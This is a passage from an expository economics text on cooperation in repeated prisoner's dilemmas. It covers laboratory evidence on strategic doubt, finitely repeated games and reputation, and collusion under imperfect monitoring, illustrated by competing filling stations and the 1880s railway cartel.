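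Neither index explains everyone's behaviour. With the filling stations' payoffs and δ = 0.75, a regression in the survey implies that about 64 percent of subjects would cooperate in the first round of their fifteenth game. The other 36 percent would give up a possible gain of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even though most of their partners would be ready to cooperate. Researchers have not yet explained why some people keep defecting under such favourable conditions.

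### How experience changes beliefs

If doubt holds people back, meeting cooperative partners should make them more willing to cooperate. In the pooled data, a subject whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game that way, usually with a different partner. Subjects were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round game than after a 5-round one.

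The effect of length is odd because, when δ is fixed, one long game is no evidence that the next will be long. Subjects generally knew how long to expect games to last. When Dal Bó asked his students how many rounds a game would last, their guesses averaged 1.96 when the correct answer was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. The effect may have come from the minority who guessed wrong, or a long game may have taught people how much a cooperative relationship could be worth.

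If a group's initial beliefs are close to SizeBAD, a few good or bad early encounters may therefore push it towards cooperation or defection. Of the nine sessions in the 2011 experiment where cooperation was risk dominant, six ended with more cooperation than they began with and three with less. To find out where behaviour would settle, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model in which students update their beliefs about partners and act on those beliefs, and simulated 1,000 sessions per treatment over a much longer run of games. Simulated cooperation stayed near 40 percent at δ = 0.5 and R = 48, and reached nearly 100 percent at δ = 0.75 and R = 48. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that theories are wrong if they predict either that patient players always end up defecting or that players always find the best equilibrium.

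People also differ in how inclined they are to cooperate when they arrive at the experiment. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects who cooperated in the first round of a session were 29 percentage points more likely to begin later games by cooperating, after controlling for the payoffs, δ and these experiences.

### Which strategies people use

When two players cooperate in every round, an observer cannot tell whether each is playing grim trigger, tit-for-tat or "always cooperate", because nobody defected. Researchers try to identify strategies in two ways. One is to pool each person's moves over many games, assume that each person follows one strategy from a fixed list with occasional mistakes, and find the mix of strategies that makes the observed moves most likely. If the list omits a popular strategy, this method wrongly attributes its moves to a similar one. The other way is to have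 people write down a complete plan, which the researchers then play for them, but being asked for a plan may change how people think about the game.

Dal Bó and Fréchette tried both methods on the same subjects and got similar results. The table shows the share of subjects in that experiment who submitted each of four strategies. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the partner's last move.

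| g | ℓ | δ | SizeBAD | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.5 | 1 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 22% | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

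Between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, many subjects switched from always defecting to a strategy that cooperates first and punishes defection, but the results for δ = 0.95 do not fit this pattern.

The survey collects 17 sets of strategy frequencies like these, most of them estimated from moves. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for a majority in 15 of them. Always cooperate is usually rare, so most people who cooperate are prepared to retaliate, as the theory requires. Tit-for-tat is popular even though its threat is generally not credible. People seem to want their partner to expect punishment, but they don't seem to check whether they would gain from carrying it out.

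The economist Yves Breitmoser has argued that most experienced subjects instead randomize after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies (the four in the table and "always cooperate") reproduce every move in 84 percent of play after the fourth repeated game, counting only games longer than one round. Random choices would rarely match a fixed rule so exactly over a long game, though they could easily do so over two or three rounds.

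### Asking people what they expect

Most of these studies infer beliefs from behaviour. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses an experiment that measured them directly. 394 Purdue University students picked one of ten strategies at the start of each of 25 repeated games, and the computer then played it for them. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought other students were to choose each strategy, under a scoring rule that rewarded accuracy. The payoffs were those of the 2011 experiment, with δ = 0.75.

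In an earlier analysis of the same data, Gill and Rosokha found that students became more optimistic about others and cooperated more after meeting a cooperative opponent. This supports the explanation that the pooled data only suggested.

Their newer analysis shows that people may defect for different reasons. One student might choose to always defect because they believe others pick among the ten strategies at random. Another might do so because they expect others to reason this way and defect. In the *level-k* model of limited reasoning, the first student is at level 1 and the second at level 2. Gill and Rosokha could place a substantial fraction of students at one of these levels. Students were more likely to be at level 2 if they scored well on a reasoning test, and more likely to be at level 2 in the last game than in the first. But thinking further ahead does not necessarily promote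 cooperation, and test scores did not predict how much students cooperated.

### Doubt in larger groups

A third filling station makes it harder to be confident that everyone will keep prices high. Suppose each of N owners plays either grim trigger or always defect, and each owner's payoff in a round depends on the share of the others who cooperate. A lone defector still earns 1 + g, and a lone cooperator still earns −ℓ. The grim-trigger threshold is then g / (1 + g) for any number of owners.

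But one permanent defector is enough to end cooperation. If an owner thinks each of the others plays grim trigger with probability p, independently of the rest, all of them do so with probability p^(N−1). Cooperating is worthwhile when

p^(N−1) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ pg + (1 − p)ℓ

The left side is the value of cooperation after the first round, multiplied by the probability of getting it. The right side is the expected cost of cooperating in the first round. With p = 1/2, this gives a risk-dominance threshold of (g + ℓ) / (g + ℓ + (1/2)^(N−2)). For the filling stations' payoffs:

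| Number of owners | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Lowest p at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.75 |

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) derived these conditions and tested them in Düsseldorf. Participants played 21 repeated games in groups of two to nine, with new groups each time. They could change their move at any moment, and each game lasted a minute on average. They cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs and 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience, but larger groups did not. The experimenters kept g, ℓ and δ the same for every group size, so a stronger temptation to defect cannot explain why larger groups cooperated less.

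Risk dominance did not work as a yes-or-no test of whether groups would cooperate here. Players could react within a tenth of a second, so δ per step was above 0.998 and cooperation was risk dominant even in groups of nine. The belief threshold rises with group size, which did match the direction of the results. Cooperation fell sharply in another version where participants could also choose intermediate levels of cooperation, although small steps might be expected to help build trust.

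The formula assumes that people treat the others' choices as independent. If an owner thinks that all her rivals reason alike, so that either all of them cooperate or none do, then extra rivals add no doubt. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to separate these two possibilities. The experiment varied the size of the group and the gain from defecting. In one comparison, the gain was lowered by just enough to offset the larger group if beliefs are independent. Over the longer run, cooperation dropped when only the group grew and did not change significantly when the gain also fell, as independent beliefs would imply. The formula did not fit initial cooperation rates well, so it seems to predict what groups settle into better than what their members first attempt.

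These groups needed everyone to cooperate, which is less likely with more people even if each is equally willing. Boczoń and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which cooperation by any two of four members was enough. Cooperation was still lower than in pairs where both had to cooperate, presumably because the four had to work out who would contribute and who would free-ride.

In a further treatment, players could send each other any messages they liked before the game began. With messages, 95 percent cooperated at the start, compared with fewer than 1 percent under the same conditions without them, and cooperation later in the game was 80 percent. When the experimenters changed δ so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium, messages had no effect. This fits Clark and Houde's explanation of the phone calls between petrol retailers in Québec.

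### Students and small stakes

American undergraduates earned an average of about $19 in Dal Bó's experiment and $26 in Dal Bó and Fréchette's. Under one of Dal Bó's payoff tables, a student who cooperated when their partner defected earned 12.5 cents less than if they had also defected. A business owner who could lose a month's income by raising prices when competitors don't might well be more cautious. The survey found no effect of payoff scale, but all the stakes it compared were small.

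The exact mix of students who took part probably matters little. In games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, gender, patience, training in economics or generosity in other games. Intelligence may be an exception. Proto and colleagues split subjects into two groups by their scores on an IQ test. When δ was high, the groups behaved alike at first, but only the high-scoring group learned to cooperate. This was a single study, and no such gap appeared at a lower δ. If the result holds up, students may cooperate more than the general public would.

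Students also seem to cooperate mainly for strategic reasons, as one would expect of businesses. Reuben and Suetens let subjects make their move depend on whether the round was the last. Subjects cooperated more when the game might continue, and few returned a partner's cooperation in a round they knew to be the last.

We can therefore reasonably expect people outside the laboratory to cooperate more when δ is higher, the sucker's loss is smaller or they have better reason to trust each other. The percentages from the experiments are much less likely to hold there, because anonymous students who cannot talk have unusually few ways to resolve their doubts. BP, by contrast, could test its rivals in Perth with real price changes.

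## A known last round and doubt about the other's motives

So far the filling stations have had no closing date. Now suppose both owners know that a bypass will open in exactly 20 weeks and take away all their traffic. Discounting hardly matters over so short a time, so we can add up the weekly profits.

In week 20, undercutting a neighbour who keeps the price high brings 5 instead of 3, and there is no week 21 in which to retaliate, so both owners set low prices. In week 19, they know that prices will be low the next week whatever they do, so they have nothing to lose by undercutting then either. The same reasoning applies to week 18, and so on back to the first week. Each owner earns 20 in total, instead of the 60 that 20 weeks of high prices would have brought.

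Game theorists call this way of solving a game from its last move *backward induction*. It gives the same answer for a thousand weeks as for 20. Even threats that would not be worth carrying out can't sustain cooperation, because every Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round leads to defection in every round.

### What the argument assumes

Backward induction leads to this result only if the last round has just one equilibrium. Suppose that after closing, the owners can sell their land together to a developer. Each gains 3 if both sign, while an owner who signs alone gains nothing and still pays a lawyer. Both signing is an equilibrium, and so is neither signing. The owners can therefore plan to sign only if neither has ever undercut. Undercutting in week 20 then gains an owner 2 but loses the 3 from the sale, so prices can stay high to the end, provided the owners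 would not forgive each other and sign anyway. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Benoit and Krishna, and separately Friedman, with showing that something like the folk theorem can hold in finite games when the stage game has several equilibria.

The closing date also has to be *common knowledge*, meaning both owners know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

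Finally, the owners must know each other's payoffs and be sure of each other's reasoning. To undercut in week 19, an owner needs to know only that her neighbour wants profit and will charge the low price in week 20. In week 18, she also needs to know that he knows the same about her. By the first week, the reasoning has 19 such steps, and doubt about any of them can make it fail.

### A small chance of a cooperative neighbour

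Suppose there are N rounds left, and an owner thinks her neighbour will play grim trigger to the very end with probability p. Otherwise he will always defect. She could defect from the start, or she could cooperate until the last round and defect then, stopping earlier if he defects. Her total payoffs, in normalised units, are:

| Her plan | Neighbour plays grim trigger | Neighbour always defects |
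|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round | N + g | −ℓ |
| Always defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Cooperating until the last round is better when p(N + g) − (1 − p)ℓ > p(1 + g), which simplifies to

p(N − 1) > (1 − p)ℓ

The left side is the expected gain from N − 1 rounds of mutual cooperation, and the right side is the expected loss from being exploited once. The temptation g drops out because she collects it once from a grim-trigger neighbour under either plan, whether at the start or at the end. With ℓ = 0.5 and p = 5 percent, N must be at least 11. The minimum rises to 51 if p is 1 percent and falls to 4 if p is 20 percent.

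This calculation shows only that profit-seeking owners cannot all defect from the start in equilibrium, because an owner with a 5 percent doubt about her neighbour's motives and 11 weeks to go would then do better by cooperating. But a profit-seeking neighbour can do the same calculation. If both plan to cooperate until the last week, she would rather undercut him one week earlier, he would then rather undercut her a week before that, and cooperation starts to unravel again.

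### How much cooperation doubt guarantees

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out how far the unravelling can go when the doubt is about tit-for-tat. In their model, one owner is certainly out for profit. She thinks her neighbour probably is too, but she allows a small probability p that he can only play tit-for-tat. Their result covers every *sequential equilibrium*, a concept that extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other and revise their beliefs as they go. The proof runs roughly as follows:

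1. If the neighbour ever departs from tit-for-tat, he reveals that he is out for profit. Backward induction then applies, and both owners go low until the end.
2. A profit-seeking neighbour therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Revealing himself brings him at most 1 + g, while the value of keeping her cooperation grows with the number of rounds left. With the filling stations' payoffs and p = 5 percent, he is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 122 rounds remain.
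3. During that time she faces tit-for-tat whatever his motives are. Each time she defects and later goes back to cooperating, she loses at least 0.5 compared with cooperating throughout, so in equilibrium she can do this only a limited number of times.

The number of rounds in which either owner defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on N, so in a long enough game the owners cooperate in almost every round.

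But the game may have to be very long. For the filling stations at p = 5 percent, the formula gives a limit of about 650 rounds, or more than 12 years of weekly prices, so it doesn't guarantee any cooperation between owners with 20 weeks left. If we exclude every equilibrium that has an alternative that is better for one owner and no worse for the other, defection can occur only in the last 123 rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose. With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, an owner whose neighbour is certain to play tit-for-tat would defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in the last ten.

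Cooperation can survive even if she knows that he is out for profit, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He then keeps imitating tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive her, and she pretends to be deceived because she earns more that way. The same is true if he knows that she knows, but she isn't sure that he does. Cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as his motives are not common knowledge.

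Not every doubt has this effect. Suppose the only doubt is whether one owner prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator in a single round. The other owner, known to care only about profit, will defect in the last round. Even an owner who prefers mutual cooperation then has no reason to cooperate in that round, so cooperation unravels as before. If each owner has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without long-run cooperation.

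### Other doubts, other outcomes

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the effect of a small doubt depends on what the players suspect. In the lopsided bargain, only one owner undercuts, every other week. Suppose each owner thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to this pattern and will go low for ever if anyone breaks it. In a long enough game, profit-seeking owners will then follow the pattern until near the end, even though one of them gets far less from it. By changing the suspected type, Fudenberg and Maskin could support nearly any outcome that the folk theorem allows for two patient players, however small the probability of that type. Anyone who explains cooperation by doubt therefore also has to explain why people suspect each other of reciprocating rather than something else.

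Reinhard Selten's *chain-store game* shows how doubt can protect a monopoly. A chain has shops in 20 towns and faces a potential competitor in each, one after another. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) uses a version in which a competitor earns 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the chain shares the market, and −0.5 if it enters and the chain starts a price war. The chain earns more than 1 in a town without competition, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights.

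In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. Fighting in the second-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, and by backward induction every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten found this implausible because he thought competitors who had watched several price wars would hesitate to enter.

Kreps and Wilson suppose instead that competitors see a 10 percent chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy them. Competitors expect this and stay out of the first 17 towns. With three towns left, a competitor enters. An ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3. If there is a fight, the next competitor raises its estimate of the probability that the chain enjoys price wars from 10 to 25 percent.

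The analysis is the same if a single rival has repeated chances to enter. If the chain is also unsure about that rival's motives, both may fight a long price war, each hoping the other will give in first.

Competitors may also learn about the chain from public news, which Dilmé and Kolb (2025) added to the game in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*. After each round, everyone receives news about the chain's true type. In a long game, the slightest suspicion then keeps competitors out only if price wars cost the chain less than a certain amount. If they cost more and the initial suspicion is weak enough, the first competitor enters no matter how many rounds are left.

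### Experiments with a known last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University. Many people cooperate at first even when they know which round is the last, contrary to backward induction. In the last repeated game of each earlier experiment, 13 to 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round when games had two rounds, 32 to 34 percent when they had four, and 63 to 93 percent when they had eight or ten. Cooperation nearly always collapsed towards the end of a game, which economists call the *end-game effect*.

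One popular explanation for the effect of length is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. But a longer game, like a higher δ, also makes cooperation more valuable without adding to the risk of trying it. To separate the two explanations, Embrey and colleagues varied both the payoffs and the number of rounds. They adapted SizeBAD, the lowest belief in a cooperative partner that makes cooperation worthwhile, to a game of N rounds:

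SizeBAD = ℓ / (N − 1 + ℓ − g)

g matters here because the comparison is with a grim trigger strategy that cooperates even in the last round. Each student played 20 or 30 repeated games with changing partners. The last three columns show how often the students cooperated.

| Rounds | g | ℓ | SizeBAD | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
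| 4 | 3 | 2.83 | 1 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Where SizeBAD was 0.41, first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between four-round and eight-round games. This suggests that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable. But each combination had only three sessions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and cooperation rates differed by 12 percentage points in the later games.

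### How cooperation unravels

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect sooner. In Selten and Stoecker's 1986 data, the round in which subjects intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth ten-round game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. In a 1993 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, the average first defection moved later, from before round 2 to after round 5.

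Embrey and colleagues explain this by two kinds of learning. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a *threshold strategy*, which cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the game. In the eight-round game with the milder payoffs, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57 percent in the first repeated game to 89 percent in the last. Early defections became rarer as a result, so the average first defection came later.

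Meanwhile, if a partner will start defecting in round 7, the best reply is to start in round 6. Among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier with every ten repeated games. The two effects cancelled out, so the average first defection came at round 5.3 in both halves of the experiment.

Unravelling is slow in this game partly because defecting a little late lowers a player's payoff only slightly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. After 1,000 repeated games, first-round cooperation could still be above 80 percent, though it was falling. In the other three treatments it soon fell below 10 percent. When the simulated students from the milder eight-round game faced the harsher payoffs, their cooperation also fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games, so the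 payoffs rather than the students seem to explain the difference. In the evolutionary simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), cooperation also died out eventually but could persist for a long time first.

It is less clear how much of this cooperation comes from doubt about the other player's type. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested that explanation by sometimes replacing the partner with a computer that played tit-for-tat. Subjects cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was 50 percent, as the model of Kreps and colleagues would suggest. A chance of 0.1 percent made no significant difference, perhaps because people already suspected that some human partners would reciprocate.

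Other evidence fits the model less well. Cox and colleagues ran a version in which one player moved first and could see how the other had behaved in an earlier experiment. That information should have reduced the doubt and therefore the cooperation, but cooperation increased. In Embrey and colleagues' simulations, removing the most cooperative students sped up the unravelling only slightly.

Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each online over 20 weekdays to see how cooperation changes over the long run. The first defection in a game initially came earlier as people played more, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected before their partner did, even though this cost them a significant amount of money.

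## Detection risk and misread signals

So far each owner has been able to read the neighbour's price board. Suppose the two stations now earn most of their profit by selling diesel to haulage firms at privately agreed prices. An owner can defect by offering a secret discount. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are now weekly averages, and sales vary so much that one bad week is not proof that the neighbour defected. Monitoring is now imperfect, so the owners may miss a real defection or suspect one that never happened.

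### Missed defections

Suppose first that nobody ever suspects an honest owner, but a secret discount comes to light only with probability q. When it does, both owners go low for ever. A single discount gains g this week and, with probability q, costs the cheat all later cooperation, which is worth δ / (1 − δ). Honesty pays when

g ≤ qδ / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ g / (g + q)

A cheat who escapes notice faces the same choice a week later, so the condition also rules out cheating until caught.

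| Chance of noticing a defection (q) | Lowest δ that deters when g = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

Patient owners can sustain cooperation with little information. If they set prices weekly and δ is 0.98, noticing about one secret discount in 49 is enough.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If detection is certain but takes L rounds, a cheat can collect 1 + g in each of those rounds, and deterrence requires δ^L ≥ g / (1 + g). With g = 1 and a delay of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84. That is slightly more than the 0.8 needed when q = 0.25, although a persistent cheat also lasts four rounds on average in that case.

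### False alarms

A haulage firm may also take its business elsewhere for reasons unrelated to a discount. Suppose both owners see the same signal, good or bad, at the end of each week. The signal is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with a higher probability r if one of them defected. After a bad signal, both owners go low for k weeks, ignore any signals during that time, and then start again.

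Let V be the value of starting a cooperative week. The owners earn 1 that week. With probability 1 − p they start another such week straight away, and with probability p they do so only after k weeks of earning 0:

V = 1 + δ(1 − p)V + δp × δ^k × V

Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (1 − δ + δp(1 − δ^k))

A defection gains g and raises the probability of a price war from p to r. The war lowers the value of the future from V to δ^k × V, so cooperating is worthwhile when

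g ≤ δ(r − p)(1 − δ^k)V

With δ = 0.9, g = 1, p = 0.1 and r = 0.9:

| Weeks of low prices after a bad signal | Expected loss from defecting (must be at least 1) | Average payoff per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92, if the owners did cooperate |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 0.73 |
| For ever | 3.79 | 0.53 |

A price war must last at least two weeks to deter cheating. Any further week only costs the owners money, because false alarms start a price war about once every 12 weeks even though nobody has cheated. If the punishment is permanent, the first false alarm ends their cooperation.

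Both owners know that the alarm was false, since neither had any reason to cheat. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because if they let bad signals pass, secret discounts would go unpunished. Farrell and Maskin studied the temptation to call off the punishment, which is presumably even stronger when nobody is to blame.

More patience doesn't remove this cost. If the punishment is just severe enough to deter, the condition above holds with equality, and combining it with the formula for V gives an average payoff of

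1 − g / (r/p − 1)

δ has dropped out. In the example the best possible average is 0.875, however patient the owners are. If p rises to 0.3, it is 0.5. If a bad signal is no more than 1 + g times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, this kind of punishment cannot sustain any cooperation at all.

The limit applies to punishments that hurt both owners at once. Chan and Zhang (2016), in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals*, describe two ways to avoid it. When the signals help to distinguish one player's defections from another's, the group can transfer payoffs from the suspect to the others, so a false alarm doesn't reduce the total payoff. Players can also collect evidence over many rounds and judge it together, which lets a single punishment provide the incentive for all of those rounds.

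### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, applied this reasoning to a market in which several firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to produce. The price depends on total output and on random shifts in demand that no firm can observe, so a drop in price may be due to weak demand or to a rival producing too much. With many firms, one rival's extra output may barely affect the price.

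The firms agree on a *trigger price*. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted total. If the price falls below it, they all return to their single-round equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price during that time, and then restrict output again. The cartel's value to a firm has the same form as V above, where p is the probability that weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger.

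Because firms can cheat by a little, in equilibrium a firm's profit from one more unit must equal the extra risk of a price war times the loss it would bring. The most profitable cartel of this type produces more than the monopoly output. Near that level, producing slightly more costs the cartel almost nothing, but it weakens the temptation to cheat and so allows shorter or rarer price wars.

Green and Porter showed that a cartel may be working as intended even when it has price wars. In their model, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. Earlier, in 1964, the economist George Stigler had argued that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to collusion, and many economists took recurrent price wars as evidence that cartels kept failing, so governments did not need to intervene.

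Their argument requires that the industry be stable, that all firms watch the same imperfect indicator, and that firms be unable to punish a suspect individually, for instance by invading its territory. The model would not suit an industry in which customers award a few large contracts by sealed bids and announce the winners.

Firms can also do better than by returning to ordinary competition for a fixed period. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, proved that some of the best symmetric equilibria use only two output levels. Pearce explained in a 1992 passage, reproduced in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), that a milder punishment that starts more readily usually wastes more profit because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

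The formula for the best average payoff shows why. Suppose a moderately low price occurs with probability 0.1 under cooperation and 0.5 after a defection, while a very low price occurs with probabilities 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. With g = 1, punishing after a moderately low price allows an average payoff of at most 0.75, while punishing only after a very low price allows up to 0.89. But a very low price follows only one defection in ten, so the punishment must be harsher. Even permanent low prices would not deter defection at δ = 0.9, though they would at δ = 0.95.

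### The railway cartel

*A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) looked for such price wars in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Cartels were legal in the United States at the time. The railways hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who announced the official rate each week. Ellison (2022) describes in an MIT lecture how Fink paid people to count the loaded wagons leaving Chicago. Fink therefore knew how much each railway carried, but not whether it had secretly charged less than the official rate. This is the reverse of Green and Porter's market, where the price is public and quantities are secret.

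Porter used 328 weekly observations from 1880 to 1886 to estimate a demand equation and a pricing equation. He let the pricing equation switch between a cooperative level and a price-war level, and two levels fitted the data far better than one. Rates averaged about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. At the start of the first war, the official rate fell from 35 to 16 cents in a single week, which no change in costs could plausibly explain.

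Sources disagree about how long the cartel was at war. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared three of them:

| Source | Stable weeks | Share of weeks in a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary reports of cheating | 203 | 38% |
| Porter's estimate from prices and quantities | 246 | 25% |
| US Senate report of 1893 | 251 | 23% |

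Green and Porter's theory predicts that price wars follow events that look like cheating. Finding two price levels isn't enough to confirm it, since a cartel that repeatedly fell apart and re-formed would also produce them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the prediction and found "some support". By his estimates, a cooperative week was followed by another about 97 percent of the time, and a price war had about a 7 percent chance of ending each week, so wars lasted around 14 weeks on average. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after total demand had been unexpectedly high or one railway had carried an unusually large share. Because prices were secret but quantities were visible, a discount would have left these signs.

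But these effects were only marginally significant, and too weak to deter cheating. Ellison estimates that a railway that cheated could have gained about 10 percent in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Either Fink was too slow to punish and the railways did cheat, as some evidence suggests, or he reacted to something missing from the data. With only eight to eleven price wars to study, it is hard to tell which.

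Mariuzzo and Walsh compared grain prices in New York with what traders had expected and found that the railway cartel's price wars tended to follow unexpected jumps in the grain price. Unusual market shares within the cartel did not seem to matter. This fits the idea that cartels start price wars after shocks they cannot interpret, but it doesn't show that the price wars were severe enough to deter the railways from cheating.

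Most cartels seem to prefer gathering better information to starting price wars. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of many industries and found that successful cartels invest heavily in watching each other. In seven of the 19 industries in their case studies, members sold through a joint agency, so they could not cut prices individually. Producers of cartonboard sent reports on orders, output and sales to a company in Zurich, which returned only the totals. In the graphite electrode cartel, a member caught cheating might have to give up some of its sales.

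The cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating broke up some of them, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement were more common causes. The case studies show little connection between general recessions and cartel breakdowns. Green and Porter's theory predicts this, because when sales fall in a recession that every firm can see, firms have no reason to suspect a rival of cheating.

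### When each player sees a different signal

Fink's wagon counts and a market price are *public* signals. Everyone sees the same signal, so everyone knows when a punishment should start and end. Under *private monitoring*, each player sees only their own signal. This is closer to Stigler's original problem, in which a firm learns about secret discounts mainly from its own lost sales. Two firms may then disagree about whether anyone has defected, and neither knows what the other believes.

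Grim trigger can fail here because an owner who sees a bad signal may prefer not to punish. Suppose each owner separately sees a bad signal with probability 0.1 if the neighbour cooperated and 0.9 if he defected. Both are supposed to cooperate in the first week, and afterwards one sees a bad signal. She expected him to cooperate, so she concludes that it was a false alarm. She also knows that he has probably seen a good signal and is 90 percent likely to cooperate again. With the filling stations' payoffs and δ = 0.9, ignoring the alarm and resuming grim trigger is worth about 3.7 to her, while starting the price war is worth about 2.0, so she would rather not punish. But if both owners reason like this, a first secret discount goes unpunished, and neither has a reason not to offer one.

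Game theorists have found several ways to restore cooperation. The early results covered signals that are almost perfect, almost public or independent of each other. In one method, developed by Ely and Välimäki and by Piccione, each player chooses at random so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A player then doesn't need to guess what the other has seen.

In 2012, Sugaya proved a much more general folk theorem for private monitoring, which needs no communication and covers games with any finite number of players. As Chan and Zhang explain, its conditions include *statistical detectability*, which requires that any deviation by one player change the pattern of the other players' signals. With enough possible signals, almost every mathematical example meets this condition, but it is less clear which real markets do. For instance, when a firm's only signal is its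 own sales, no familiar economic assumption about customers guarantees that the condition holds.

Chan and Zhang don't need this condition if players can talk to and pay each other. Each player must observe his or her own payoff, and any deviation from the best joint outcome must lower the group's total. Players report their signals only at the end of a long block of rounds. If someone reports earnings below a target, all the others pay a penalty equal to the shortfall, so a player who harms the group pays for the harm. Further payments, which work like side bets, keep players motivated if they learn early that a penalty is unlikely. If the players are patient enough, they do almost as well as they would under perfect cooperation. Nobody knows whether they could do as well in this setting without communicating.

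These theorems show that private information does not rule out cooperation between sufficiently patient players. But the strategies in the proofs are complicated, and two diesel sellers are unlikely to discover them on their own.

### What people do with noisy signals

People in laboratory experiments use simpler methods. They are often *lenient*, meaning they let a first apparent defection pass, and *forgiving*, meaning they return to cooperation after punishing.

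In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette gave both players the same imperfect signal of what they had done and varied its accuracy. Cooperation declined as the noise increased. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber set δ = 0.875 and had a computer reverse each intended move with probability 1/16 or 1/8. The partner saw only the resulting move. Subjects cooperated substantially more in treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. In those treatments, the highest-earning strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving.

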